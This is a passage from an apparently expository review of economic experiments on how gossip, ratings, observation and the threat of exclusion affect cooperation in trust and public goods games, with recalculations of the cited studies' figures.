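| No ratings | 2.24 | 11.9% | 0.65 |
| Only the person rated | 3.60 | 15.9% | 0.77 |
| Later partners too | 4.57 | 24.3% | 1.07 |

(The last column divides the average amount returned by the average amount sent.)

The paper's abstract states that both kinds of rating improve cooperation. This is correct for investors, who sent significantly more with private ratings than with none. But trustees did not return a significantly larger share (p = 0.20), and they are the better test, because an investor may send more in the hope of getting more back. Trustees clearly returned a larger share than without ratings only when future partners could see their record. That was also the only treatment in which investors as a whole got back more than they sent. The result for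 private ratings resembles the null result Capraro and colleagues found with stars.

Yet trustees responded to private criticism when they received it. After a negative point, they raised the share they returned by about 12 percentage points more than trustees who received no rating. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, because people who return unusually little in one round tend to return more in the next. Allowing for that, Lumeau and colleagues estimated the effect at 5.5 percentage points and could detect no difference between private and public criticism.

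Private criticism was rare, however. Investors rated their trustee 30 per cent of the time when others would see the rating, but only 12 per cent when nobody else would. Lumeau and colleagues think this explains most of why private ratings had a weak effect. The treatment with costly ratings in Trento supports this explanation. Disapproval can change behaviour, but few people will pay to express it to a single stranger.

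### Does it matter whether others can recognise you?

If image value comes from a fear of being recognised, a photograph should have more effect than a number. Guo (2023) tested this in *Doing Good in the Digital World* with 308 people at Columbia University, most of them students. They played 32 rounds of a public goods game in fixed groups of four. In the baseline treatment, players had no identifiers and learned only the group's total contribution. In the other treatments, each player had a three-digit number, a photograph or a cartoon avatar of their own design, and everyone saw the four individual contributions. In half of these treatments, each contribution appeared beneath the player's identifier. In the rest, Guo listed the contributions from largest to smallest without showing whose they were.

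Baseline players contributed an average of 47 per cent of their points. The averages in the other groups were:

| Identifier | Contributions listed without owners | Contributions shown with owners |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 69% | 77% |
| Avatar | 54% | 79% |
| Photograph | 70% | 79% |

All of these except the 54 per cent were significantly higher than the baseline. Players contributed as much when identified by a three-digit number as when identified by their own photograph, although nobody could recognise them from the number after the experiment. Fear of what might happen outside the laboratory therefore explains little of the increase.

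Image value does not explain all of it either, because the baseline players could not see individual contributions. When players could see them, they gave more after learning that others had given more than they had, and less after someone had given nothing. People may do this to match a group standard even if they do not care how they look. Comparing the two columns of the table is cleaner, since players in both saw the same four amounts. Contributions averaged about 64 per cent when players could not tell whose they were and 78 per cent when they could. This 14-point difference is a better estimate of how much people value having their name, or number, attached to a generous act.

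Even in this comparison, contributions could have had material consequences later, because players who saw who made each contribution could follow one person's record for 32 rounds. They could do little with that knowledge, though, since a player who punished a free rider by contributing less would also have hurt the other two members.

Guo describes a 2004 experiment in which Andreoni and Petrie showed players photographs of their group, individual contributions, or both. Showing either one alone had no significant effect, but showing both raised contributions substantially. This fits the idea of image value, because people can't think better of a player for a contribution unless they know who made it.

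### Pictures of eyes

A picture of eyes on the wall makes people feel watched, but nobody is there to form an opinion of them, so any effect would have to come from habit or from a reminder that people usually do watch. In *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, Northover and three colleagues combined the existing experiments in two meta-analyses and found no effect on generosity. One of these covered 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, according to The Psychologist. Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) also combined experiments on moral judgement, with inconsistent results. A later field study, *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behavior among anonymous strangers* (Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues, 2018), came to the same conclusion as the generosity analyses.

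Daniel Nettle, one of the researchers behind the original findings, accepts in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022) that the effect may be fragile in economic games, but objects that the generosity meta-analysis left out field studies by his own group. There is some support for an effect on other behaviour. *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* combined 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that images of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 per cent. One possible reason for the difference is that people caught stealing or littering can expect trouble, whereas people who give little to a stranger usually face none.

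Pictures of eyes failed to make people more generous, which is evidence against the idea that laboratory participants behave well out of a reflex. This is little evidence against image value, because image value requires a real person to hold the opinion. Bradley and colleagues found that real observers had a small effect on generosity even without consequences. The effect accounts for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in generosity, but it is larger than the effect of the pictures.

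### Gossip as a reminder

Gossip may also affect the person who hears it. A listener who hears that somebody disapproves of a free rider learns what people expect, and may contribute more as a result. *Norm talk and human cooperation* describes four experiments on this idea. "Norm talk" is any remark that states or implies what people should do, so it includes direct appeals ("We should each contribute a lot to the group") and gossip ("Person B contributed very little and I disapprove").

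In the first experiment, 212 online workers played 31 rounds of a public goods game in fixed groups of four. In each round, they either kept or contributed all their points. After every five rounds, players in the norm-talk groups saw what one other member had done and could send a message to a third member. They chose gossip, an appeal, or both from menus. The recipient could then agree or disagree.

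Cooperation jumped after each exchange of messages and then declined. On average, it rose from 18 per cent just before an exchange to 28 per cent just after when contributions paid a low return, and from 45 to 60 per cent when they paid a higher return. The increase lasted about three rounds, or about two in the second experiment, which tested appeals and gossip separately as well as together. The control groups had no message rounds, so part of each jump may be due to the pause.

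In the second experiment, groups whose only option was to gossip cooperated the most. Listeners had about 2.6 times the odds of cooperating in the next round after a message that praised a contributor or criticised a free rider, whether or not they had agreed with it. Sending such a message did not predict whether the sender cooperated. Direct appeals were followed by more cooperation mainly when the listener accepted them. These results for messages are correlations, since the players chose what to send.

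The third experiment asked readers what such messages meant. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated gossip almost as high as an open appeal (1.53 versus 1.57) for conveying that people should contribute. They also took gossip as a sign that the gossiper disliked people who don't contribute. A listener could easily infer that the gossiper might later say the same about them, so the reminder and the threat of gossip are hard to separate.

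Free conversation has a longer effect, though not only because of gossip. In *Gossip drives vicarious learning and facilitates social connection*, Jolly and Chang had 954 people play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of six, with no way to fine or exclude anyone. In some groups, each player could exchange short private messages with one other member every round. These groups contributed about a fifth more on average than groups without messages (61.3 against 51.2), and their contributions fell by 1.2 a round instead of 3.1.

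Only 15 to 22 per cent of the messages were about other players' behaviour, and a larger share were casual chat. Players could also make plans, encourage each other or become friendly, any of which might have raised contributions. Groups whose members received more gossip cooperated more, but Jolly and Chang did not control how much people gossiped, and cooperative groups may have been more talkative. Chat also made players more forgiving. When everyone's contributions were visible, how much players liked a neighbour depended less on that neighbour's contributions if the two could chat. A friend's good opinion may therefore be a weaker incentive to contribute than a stranger's, because it is harder to lose.

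### How much will people pay for a good image, and for how long?

Most of these effects cost players very little. In the experiment by Masclet and colleagues, players got back 0.4 tokens for each token they contributed, so each one cost them 0.6. They contributed 2.4 more tokens a round under free disapproval, which cost them about 1.5 tokens, or 5 US cents at the American exchange rate. In Guo's experiment, players gave up about 6 cents more a round than in the baseline when they were identified by number and their contributions were visible. Cooperating cost 10 cents in the star-rating experiment, so a concern for image worth 5 or 6 cents would rarely have been enough to change a choice there. The dictators in Wisconsin gave up dollars, but in front of people who knew their faces.

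People's responses vary widely around these averages. In Trento, half of the groups with private ratings contributed more than 10 tokens on average, compared with 2 of the 14 groups without ratings. But another 6 of the rated groups contributed less than 6 tokens, like most groups in the baseline. In Guo's experiment, players contributed everything in 17 per cent of baseline decisions and in 62 per cent of decisions shown under their identifier. Players in Jolly and Chang's chat groups tended to contribute either everything or nothing. Approval seems to matter a great deal to some people and hardly at all to others, and if a group has enough people of the second kind, the rest can end up contributing less too.

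In most of these experiments, the effect also weakened over time. Contributions and ratings declined together in Trento, and trustees in Rennes returned about one percentage point less each round. The main exception is Guo's groups, where players whose contributions appeared under their identifiers still gave more than baseline players in the 32nd round, which they knew was the last. These players were known only by number, so by then they had nothing to gain from a good reputation. Some may have kept giving out of habit, but others probably did not want to be the one who gave nothing at the end.

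## What changes when the next partner hears the gossip?

In most of these games, players valued the good opinion of people who could do nothing for them at only a few cents a round. But a listener who is about to play with the target can withhold a gift or invest less, even if they have to accept the partner they are given. The target then has a material reason to behave well, provided that listeners treat people according to what they hear.

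### Do listeners act on gossip?

Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007), in *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, tested how gossip affects giving in 14 groups of nine students. Donors decided whether to give money to a partner. They could see how the partner had treated others, and sometimes they also read another player's comment about the partner. According to MindBlog's *facts are no match for gossip* (2007), donors were more likely to give after reading that the partner was a "generous player", and less likely after reading "nasty miser". The comments swayed donors even when the partner's record contradicted them.

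Gossip of this kind substitutes for a record of how someone has behaved, and people also respond to the record itself. *Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020) describes a replication of Wedekind and Milinski's experiment at Middlesex University in London. Sixty people played 12 rounds in groups of ten. In each round, the computer paired them, and one member of each pair chose whether to give the other money. A player's score rose by one point for each gift and fell by one for each refusal, and donors saw the recipient's score before they decided. Recipients who were given money had scores 0.92 points above their group's average for that round, while those who were refused had scores 0.46 points below it (p = 0.015).

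The comparison covers only players who both gave and refused at least once, about 40 of the 60. In a second analysis, of individual decisions, the effect was significant only when the researchers left out players who always gave or always refused. Those players ignored reputations, so leaving them out makes the group look more discriminating than it was. The main finding is still fairly secure, because by the researchers' count nine earlier papers had reproduced it in some form, four of them by other teams.

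Donors preferred people with good scores, but those people did not finish the game richer. The correlation between final score and final income was slightly negative and not significant. Donors gave about 70 per cent of the time, so people with poor scores still received money, and income depended heavily on how often the computer happened to pick someone as a recipient. Twelve rounds may be too few for people to earn back what they gave to build a good reputation.

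Donors in these games gain nothing directly by checking a partner's record, but an investor in a trust game has a selfish reason to check, because the trustee may keep everything the investor sends. Gossip should therefore matter more in trust games.

### A trust game with a third person

In *Gossip and the Efficiency of Interactions*, Fehr and Sutter (2016) had 528 students play a trust game for ten rounds with randomly drawn partners. Investors and trustees each began every round with 8 units, worth 10 euro cents apiece. As usual, the experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent.

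In the baseline treatment, only the investor and the trustee played. In the observation treatment, a third player saw what share of the tripled money the trustee returned, but could not tell anyone. In the gossip treatment, the third player could also write a message of up to 300 characters to the investor whom the trustee would meet in the next round. In the noisy treatment, a message reaching an investor had a 20 per cent chance of being about the wrong trustee, and everyone knew this.

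To send the investor a message, the gossiper named the highest price they would pay, from 0 to 8 units, and the computer drew a price at random. If the drawn price was no higher than the gossiper's limit, the gossiper paid the drawn price and the investor received the message. The gossiper's earnings did not depend on what the other two did.

| Treatment | Units sent | Units returned | Average share returned | Investor's earnings | Trustee's earnings |
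|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.55 | 5.03 | 31% | 8.48 | 16.62 |
| Observation | 5.60 | 6.95 | 35% | 9.35 | 17.85 |
| Noisy gossip | 5.47 | 6.65 | 36% | 9.18 | 17.76 |
| Gossip | 6.41 | 10.17 | 51% | 11.76 | 17.06 |

(The earnings follow from the amounts sent and returned.)

Investors barely recovered what they sent in the baseline, but with gossip they made a profit of nearly 4 units a round. Trustees also earned slightly more with gossip, even though they returned twice as much, because investors sent them more.

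Fehr and Sutter report that gossip raised efficiency by 28 per cent. They appear to have divided the increase in the amount sent, from 4.6 to 6.4 units, by the higher figure. The amount sent rose by about 41 per cent from the baseline. The combined earnings of investor and trustee rose by only 15 per cent, from 25.1 units to 28.8, because they include the 16 units the two players started each round with, whatever they did.

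That figure leaves out what the gossipers paid. If every price from 0 to 8 was equally likely, a gossiper willing to pay at most P units paid P²/16 units on average. These limits averaged 2.23 units and, given how much they varied, the average payment was about 0.6 units a round, or roughly a sixth of the gain.

### Did trustees respond to the threat or to the messages?

Gossipers wrote a message 83 per cent of the time, but only 26 per cent of possible messages reached an investor, so most investors heard nothing about the trustee they were facing. In the other cases, the gossiper had either written no message or refused to pay the price the computer drew for sending it.

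Trustees changed their behaviour before any message could arrive. In the first round, they returned an average of 9.4 units in the gossip treatment and 6.1 in the baseline. Investors had expected about the same return in both treatments (8.8 and 8.5 units) and sent nearly the same amounts. By the second round, they had learned from the first-round returns and expected 9.6 units with gossip and 7.8 without. The threat of gossip thus made trustees more generous, and investors then became more trusting.

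It is less clear how much of this came from being watched. Observed trustees returned 1.9 units more than trustees in the baseline, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). In the 2016 working paper, Fehr and Sutter concluded that observation alone was not enough to change trustees' behaviour. But in the abstract of the published version, *Gossip and the efficiency of interactions* (2019), they attribute a large part of gossip's effect to observation alone.

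The 2016 figures are compatible with the later interpretation. Observation without gossip increased returns by 37 per cent as much as gossip did, and the amount sent by 56 per cent as much. Only the increase in the amount sent was significant. But each treatment had only eight independent groups. If we treat the reported test statistic as the difference divided by its standard error, the effect of observation on returns could be anything from slightly below zero to almost as large as the effect of gossip. The working paper was therefore wrong to treat a non-significant result as no effect. Gossip did have an effect beyond that of observation, since trustees returned 3.2 units more when the observer could talk (p = 0.016).

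Here too, the experimenters added an audience and a consequence at the same time. The next investor could both think badly of the trustee and send less money. Sending the message to an investor who would never meet the trustee would have separated the two, much as Wu and colleagues did by sending gossip about lottery tickets to a stranger. The noisy treatment is a partial substitute.

### What did a bad report cost?

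After a negative message, investors sent an average of 3.2 units, compared with 6.0 after a neutral message and 7.2 after a positive one. When no message arrived, they sent 6.7. Fehr and Sutter suggest that investors took silence as good news. Silence was a weak signal, though, because three quarters of messages never arrived. Investors may instead have learned that trustees in this treatment usually returned about half.

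These figures give a rough estimate of pD. A positive message instead of a negative one brought the trustee 4 more units from the next investor, or 12 after tripling. Since 26 per cent of messages arrived, the expected gain was

0.26 × 12 = 3.1 units

for a trustee who planned to keep all of the extra money, and about half that for one who planned to return half of it. Returning the share that was typical with gossip, instead of the share typical in the baseline, cost between 3 and 4 units on an average investment. (The range depends on whether one averages the shares or divides average returns by average receipts.) So generosity at best roughly paid for itself, and for a trustee who meant to go on being generous it did not.

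Trustees may have overestimated how much strangers would pay to talk about them, or they may have disliked the thought of a bad report for its own sake. The calculation cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that trustees as a group gained from generosity that was not clearly profitable for any one of them. Most investors had no report, so a generous trustee mainly raised investors' expectations of all trustees.

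In the noisy treatment, the average share that trustees returned fell from 51 to 36 per cent, about the same level as in the observation treatment. Yet gossipers wrote nearly as often (81 per cent of the time), and about as many messages got through. The observer saw the same behaviour and could still describe it to someone. If trustees were generous mainly because they disliked being talked about, a 20 per cent chance of a mix-up should have made little difference.

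The material incentive fell by much more than 20 per cent, because investors also gave less weight to messages they could not rely on. They sent 5.2 units after a positive message and 4.1 after a negative one, a difference worth 3.3 units to the trustee after tripling. With a 25 per cent chance of delivery and an 80 per cent chance that the message was about the right person, the expected gain was about 0.7 units, compared with 3.1 without the noise. These averages come from few messages, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the fall explains why a modest amount of noise could undo most of what gossip had added.

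Trustees' decision times also suggest that they were thinking about what would follow. They took an average of 17.5 seconds with gossip and 16.4 with noisy gossip, but only about 13 in the other two treatments. Yet trustees in the noisy treatment were no more generous than those who were merely observed. Some of them may have thought about the next investor and concluded that a message would not matter much.

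### When the next partner sees the act

At best, gossip could give the next investor an accurate report every time. *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2009) tested something close to this with 240 people, mostly students at two English universities. An investor could keep 2 pounds, leaving the trustee with nothing, or invest them. If the investor invested them, the trustee had 8 pounds and could split the money equally or keep it all. Everyone played five rounds of this game, then ten more under one of four sets of rules, with a new partner each round. The experimenters paid people for two rounds drawn at random.

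In the last ten rounds of some sessions, investors learned whether the trustee had split or kept the money the previous time someone invested. In other sessions, the trustee could send a non-binding message saying what they would do, which economists call cheap talk.

| Information for the investor | Investors who invested | Trustees who then split the money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 41% |
| Message from the trustee | 41% | 40% |
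| Trustee's last decision | 63% | 82% |
| Both | 71% | 88% |

A promise from the trustee had almost no effect, while a single past decision doubled the rate of splitting. A trustee who plans to keep the money can still promise to share it, so the investor learns little from a promise. A record of splitting cost the trustee 4 pounds if the experimenters drew that round. Fehr and Sutter's messages were also only words, but they came from somebody with no stake in the investor's decision.

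When investors had the record, they invested 83 per cent of the time with a trustee who had last split the money and 18 per cent of the time with one who had last kept it. A trustee who always split could therefore expect about 3.3 pounds a round (0.83 × 4), and one who always kept the money about 1.4 (0.18 × 8). Without the record, investors invested 40 per cent of the time whatever the trustee had done before, so keeping the money was more profitable, earning 3.2 pounds a round compared with 1.6 for splitting.

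This is a much stronger incentive than the one in Budapest, where players relied on their own patchy scores. In Fehr and Sutter's experiment, too, only about one investor in four heard about a trustee's conduct. The games differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the effect of gossip depends heavily on whether it reaches the next partner.

Splitting fell sharply in the last round, to about the level in sessions where investors had no record to consult. Everyone knew which round was the last, so trustees knew that no later investor would learn what they did. This removed the audience along with the consequence, since only the investor affected would see the decision. A trustee who cared about future partners' opinion for its own sake would therefore also have had less reason to split, so the drop does not rule out image value.

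Investors' behaviour in the last round is more informative. They became much less willing to invest, even with trustees who had just treated someone else well. If they had been investing to reward good conduct, they should have continued. They seem to have used the record mainly to predict what the trustee would do, and to have realised that it was a poor guide when no more rounds would follow. Bracht and Feltovich add that some investors still trusted people with good records, so a wish to reward them may have played a smaller part.

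### Gossip and fines in a group

An investor who hears bad news about a trustee can keep the money, but a listener in a public goods game who contributes less to punish a free rider also hurts the rest of the group. Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, tested whether gossip still helps in such a game. They recruited 265 people on Mechanical Turk, who played four rounds in groups of four and never met the same person twice. Each player had 10 points a round, worth 10 US cents, and the experimenters doubled whatever the group contributed.

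In some groups, players could write a free note about each of the other members for that member's next group to read. In others, they could fine each other, paying one point to take three from the target. Some groups had both options, and some had neither. Players who wrote notes often asked the reader to act on them. Wu and colleagues quote one that reads "Please treat this person nicely. They are very generous," and another that reads "Sent 0. Be an ass to him."

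Players contributed 7.44 points a round when they could gossip and 6.38 when they could not. Wu and colleagues report in their abstract that gossip increased cooperation, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). They had replaced participants who dropped out with a strategy that always contributed 5 points, and when they included those decisions in the analysis, the p-value rose to 0.062. The best estimate is still a rise of about one point, but the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of two.

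The result for earnings looks much stronger, mostly because of the groups that could also fine each other. Players who could gossip earned 64.3 points over the four rounds, compared with 55.9 for players who couldn't (p = 0.002). In the groups that could fine, gossip raised earnings by 13.3 points. The differences that Wu and colleagues report between the other conditions imply an increase of only about 3.4 points without fines, which is well within the range of chance.

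The larger gain came mainly from less punishment. Players assigned an average of 1.21 points of fines a round when fining was their only option, and 0.49 when they could also gossip. They received 0.97 and 0.35 points respectively. Each point assigned cost the punisher one point and each point received cost the target three, so over four rounds the saving was

4 × (0.72 + 3 × 0.62) = 10.3 points

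out of the 13.3. People who could complain to the next group apparently felt less need to pay for revenge. That is a real benefit, but it depends on having a costly system of fines to replace. For groups with no such system, the experiment gives only modest evidence that gossip helps when nobody can exclude a free rider.

### Does the trust outlast the gossip?

After the public goods game, the same people played two rounds of a trust game in which nobody could gossip or fine. Investors who had earlier been able to gossip sent 7.9 of their 10 points, compared with 6.4 for the others (p = 0.025). Trustees returned 40 per cent of what they received, compared with 32 per cent (p = 0.020).

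The gossip cannot have told investors whom to trust, because the notes described only members of the reader's own group and, in Wu and colleagues' schedule, nobody played the trust game with someone they had shared a group with. Players from the gossip conditions may have formed a better opinion of people in general, or got used to cooperating. Trustees in those conditions also received more from investors, which may partly explain why they returned a larger share.

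Kuwabara (2015), in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, avoided that problem by replacing the partners with a computer program. In one experiment, 101 students hired agents for up to 10 hours of work at a time. They did not know that the agents were simulated and always did the job well. Some students could see and give ratings. Others had a contract that fined a bad agent 90 per cent of the time, dealt with the same agent throughout, or had no protection. After eight rounds, everyone moved to a new market with unfamiliar agents and no protection.

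Trust fell in all three protected groups. Those who had used ratings still bought about 1.6 hours more than people who had never had protection. Those who had dealt with a single agent bought about as much as the unprotected group, and those who had relied on contracts bought less. Kuwabara then repeated the experiment with a weaker contract that, while in force, produced about as much trust as ratings did. Trust was again higher afterward among people who had used ratings, so the earlier difference was not just a reaction to losing a very strong guarantee.

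Kuwabara's explanation is that a contract makes good behaviour look forced. A rating leaves some risk, so people who trust a stranger or deal honestly can credit themselves for it and come to think of themselves as trusting or honest. None of the experiments measured this directly. In a separate survey of eBay users, people with more positive feedback were more trusting and trustworthy in a later game, but only if the survey had asked about their feedback first. So any such change in how people see themselves may affect what they do only after a reminder.

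The evidence for trustworthiness, which matters more for the threat of gossip, is weaker. In another of Kuwabara's experiments, 83 students played the agents, and 21 of them received ratings from simulated clients for 20 rounds. When the ratings stopped, the quality of their work dropped sharply. It was still higher than that of agents who had never been rated (p = 0.03), but not detectably different from the quality of the unrated agents' work in their first three rounds (p = 0.12). Kuwabara concludes that ratings may keep people's standards from slipping without making them more trustworthy than they were at the start.

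Even that may not happen with real partners. Kuwabara describes a 2004 experiment by Bohnet and Huck in which trust and trustworthiness fell back to the baseline once the reputation system was removed. That system showed only the last round, Kuwabara notes, and cooperation had rarely exceeded 50 per cent, so people had little good experience to carry forward. Yet Bracht and Feltovich's trustees also had a record of only one decision, and they split the money more than 80 per cent of the time until the end approached. They largely stopped doing so when they knew that nobody else would hear of it.

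One possible reason for the difference is that those trustees were still playing the same game and knew exactly what had changed. Participants in the experiments by Kuwabara and by Wu and colleagues had moved on to a new market or a new game, where they may have kept doing what had recently worked. They played only two to four rounds there, so it is unclear how long the habit would have lasted if others had taken advantage of it.

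## What changes when listeners can exclude or choose people?

Listeners can punish a free rider by contributing less, but this also hurts the rest of the group. A vote to exclude lets them act against that person alone. *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014) measured how much such a vote increases cooperation beyond the effect of gossip alone.

### Notes with and without a vote

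The experiment had nine sessions of 24 people, 216 in all. Everyone played three versions of the four-player public goods game described at the beginning, with points worth 2.5 US cents each. Each version lasted six rounds, and the order varied between sessions. Players joined a new group every round and never met the same person twice within a version. They knew each other only by letters, which changed between versions so that no reputation carried over.

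In the basic game, players contributed and then saw what their three partners had given. In the gossip game, each player could also write a note about one of those partners for that person's next group to read. In the third version, after reading the notes and before contributing, players could also vote anonymously to exclude one member. A player who received two votes sat out the round and earned nothing.

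| Game | First-round contribution (out of 10) | Total over six rounds (out of 60) | Trend over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.91 | 17.54 | Fell |
| Gossip | 6.01 | 29.79 | Fell more slowly |
| Gossip and a vote | 6.80 | 42.89 | Rose |

Gossip alone raised contributions by 12 points, or 70 per cent, so it can have a large effect even when nobody can exclude or choose anyone. The vote added another 13 points, although the totals count excluded players as contributing nothing. In the rounds they played, people gave about 8 points out of 10. The vote also stopped contributions from declining, which gossip alone did not.

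In the first round of each version, players chose before anyone had written a note or cast a vote, so the first-round differences show the effect of the threat alone. The prospect of notes raised contributions by 1.1 points, and the prospect of a vote raised them by a further 0.8. At 0.8 points a round, the vote would have added less than 5 points over six rounds. Most of its effect therefore came later, after players had seen others excluded, missed a round themselves, or found that their remaining partners contributed well.

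The next group read the notes in both gossip games, and only its power to act on them differed, so a wider audience cannot explain the extra contributions. The star-rating experiment did not separate consequences from audience in this way. Image value might explain some of the extra contributions, because being voted out by strangers is unpleasant as well as expensive. Feinberg and colleagues mention brain research in which social exclusion produced responses similar to those of physical pain.

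### From a bad note to an empty seat

Players used 85 per cent of their chances to write a note in the gossip game and 82 per cent in the game with a vote. The further someone's contribution fell below the group's average, the more notes the others wrote about them.

Three coders who did not know the hypotheses classified each note as positive, negative or neutral. Feinberg and colleagues then gave every player a score from −3 (three negative notes) to +3 (three positive notes). Each point lower on this scale more than tripled the odds of exclusion. The voters had not played with the target in that game and could not look up past contributions, so they could judge the target only by the notes. The study therefore shows how gossip led to exclusion much more clearly than the studies that relied on questionnaires about motives.

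Groups also never excluded a player who had contributed the most in their previous group. Exclusion was still common, and about 15 per cent of players missed a round when it was possible. Each group could exclude only one of its four members, so more than half of the groups must have excluded someone.

### Did the gossip game have consequences?

Gossip also had material consequences in the game without a vote, because players who read a bad note could contribute less. A player who contributes all 10 points gets half of them back and so loses 5. If a good report instead of a bad one makes each of the next three partners contribute y points more, the player gains 1.5y, which recovers this loss if y is at least 3.3. That condition is hard to meet when the average contribution was only 5, but it shows that D was not zero, so the 12-point increase from gossip does not measure image value.

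Feinberg and colleagues suggest that gossip may also have helped cause the decline. A player who reads that a new partner gave nothing last time may contribute less to avoid being exploited, and the other two members then see a low contribution without knowing why.

Exclusion is a much stronger incentive. Suppose the other three members contribute 8 points each. A player who contributes everything earns 17 points and one who contributes nothing earns 22, so free riding still gains 5 points. But an excluded player loses all of the next round's earnings, which would be at least 17 points in such a group. For a player who cares only about money, contributing makes sense if it lowers the risk of exclusion by about 30 percentage points (5 ÷ 17). Each negative note more than tripled the odds of exclusion, so three could easily make that much difference.

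### Why did the multiplier fall?

When a group excluded someone, the experimenters multiplied the contributions of the remaining three by 1.5 instead of 2. This kept the return on each contributed point at half a point, because 1.5 ÷ 3 equals 2 ÷ 4. If the multiplier had stayed at 2, the return would have risen to two thirds of a point, and contributions might have risen for that reason alone.

The change also affected whether it paid to exclude somebody. Suppose three members contribute g points each and the fourth contributes x. If all four play, each of the three earns

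10 − g + ½(3g + x) = 10 + ½g + ½x

If they exclude the fourth member, each earns

10 − g + ½(3g) = 10 + ½g

Excluding someone therefore costs each of the others half of what that person would have contributed. Excluding a complete free rider neither costs them anything nor benefits them, unless it leads people to contribute more. With a multiplier of 2, each would have earned 10 + g in a group of three, and excluding anyone who gave less than the rest would have raised the others' earnings. The lower multiplier removed this reason to vote for exclusion.

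It also meant that excluding someone lowered the players' combined earnings. Feinberg and colleagues found that earnings suffered in the early rounds of the game with a vote, but average individual earnings there were the highest of the three games by round 5, and group earnings were by round 6. Judging by their figures, players earned about 78 points each over all six rounds in the basic game, 90 with gossip, and 86 with gossip and a vote. (The last figure is an estimate that assumes people contributed about equally in groups of three and four.) Exclusion produced the most cooperation but probably slightly lower earnings than gossip alone. In a longer game it would probably have produced higher earnings, because earnings were still rising at the end.

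### Nine sessions, not 216 separate people

The statistical tests treat the 216 players as independent, but they weren't. In each game, a player met 18 of the other 23 people in the session, so one stingy group in the first round could lower contributions across the whole session.

The main results are fairly robust to this. By a standard correction, if the responses of two people in the same session have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + 23ρ times as large as the tests assume. With ρ = 0.1, standard errors are 1.8 times as large, which leaves the effect of gossip 7.7 standard errors from zero and the extra effect of the vote 5.8. With only nine sessions, an effect must be about 2.3 standard errors from zero to be significant. If everyone in a session responded identically, the effect of gossip would still be significant, at 2.9 standard errors, but the extra effect of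 the vote, at 2.1, would fall just short.

With the same correlation of 0.1, the first-round difference between the two gossip games falls from 3.0 standard errors to 1.6. The correlation may well be smaller in a first round, because players could have influenced each other only through earlier games. Still, the evidence that the vote worked as a threat before anyone had used it is weaker than the evidence for its effect over six rounds.

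### Exclusion without gossip

An earlier experiment supports both findings, and its analysis is more cautious. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, put students at Brown University in groups of 16 for 15 rounds. Everyone could see what each other member contributed, so nobody needed gossip to find out. In the expulsion game, players could vote after each round except the last. If at least half of the group voted against someone, that person moved to a second group for the remaining rounds and received half as much money to play with.

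Without expulsion, contributions fell from 67 per cent of the maximum in the first round to 8 per cent in the last. When the same people then played with expulsion, they started at 83 per cent and reached about 98 per cent by round 12. Other students who began with the expulsion game contributed 87 per cent in their first round, so practice does not explain the higher contributions. Cinyabuguma and colleagues still found a significant difference when they compared whole sessions instead of individuals (p = 0.0145, one-tailed), even with expelled players included.

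Players could see individual contributions in both games, but contributions still collapsed in the first, so visibility alone had little effect. Adding the vote changed the outcome, although it also let people express disapproval. Players saw how many votes each person had received, so even an unsuccessful vote could serve as a warning.

An earlier version of the paper, *Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (2004), reports an exceptionally sharp drop in contributions in the last round, when the group could no longer expel anyone. Many players had apparently been contributing to avoid being expelled.

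### What do excluded players do when they return?

Excluded players in Feinberg and colleagues' experiment missed only one round at a time, so they could improve when they returned. They contributed 2.86 points more in the round after their exclusion than in the round before it. Other players' contributions rose by only 0.26 points over the same period.

Exclusion probably caused some of this increase, but the comparison exaggerates it, because many people who had just given unusually little would have given more next time anyway. A better comparison would be with players who gave equally little but were not excluded. Feinberg and colleagues also point out that returning players' contributions did not differ significantly from everyone else's in three of the four rounds they tested. In two of those three, however, the difference was close to significant (p = 0.09 and 0.053), so some returning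 players may still have been giving less than the others.

Returning players also could not take revenge, because they joined a group of strangers. In Solda and Villeval's (2020) *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, excluded players returned to the people who had voted against them. Groups of four decided how much to take from a common pot over 20 rounds, and two votes could exclude a member. When the experimenters set the length of exclusion, players held back more after returning from three rounds of exclusion than from one. The difference was smaller when the group chose the length. Players excluded for the short term when the group could have chosen the long one were also more forgiving toward those who had voted against them. They seem to have taken the shorter exclusion as a warning rather than an attack.

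### Competing to be chosen

To avoid exclusion, a player only has to look better than the worst member of the group. If four people have contributed 4, 6, 7 and 9 points, the one who gave 4 is most at risk. If that player gives 6.5 next time, the one who gave 6 is now most at risk and has a reason to give more too. Contributions can keep rising even though nobody is trying to be the most generous. Feinberg and colleagues think this happened in their experiment, and that the effect would have been stronger if players could also have chosen whom to include.

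When people can choose their partners, the person with the best reputation gets chosen, so people compete to appear more generous than their rivals. Biologists call this competitive altruism, a term *Biological trade and markets* credits to Roberts. The paper describes the aim as being known as the "best Samaritan" on the block, since being a good one is no longer enough.

Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, tested the idea with pairs of people who could each donate up to 10 dollars. According to *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, the experimenters doubled the donations and split them equally between the two. A third person then played with one of the pair, who was picked at random in some conditions and by the third person in another. People gave more when the third person could choose than when that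 person knew what they had given but could not choose.

Giardini and colleagues combined competitive altruism with gossip. In sessions of 16, 160 students in Valencia, each identified by the name of a moon, played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 50 points each per round and a multiplier of 1.5. They then had five minutes to exchange messages saying that somebody "cooperates" or "does not cooperate", and repeated both steps in new groups. Finally, two randomly drawn leaders took turns choosing members for two groups of eight, which played a single round with a multiplier of 3. In the competitive treatment, only the group that contributed more was paid for this last round, while in the other treatment both groups were paid.

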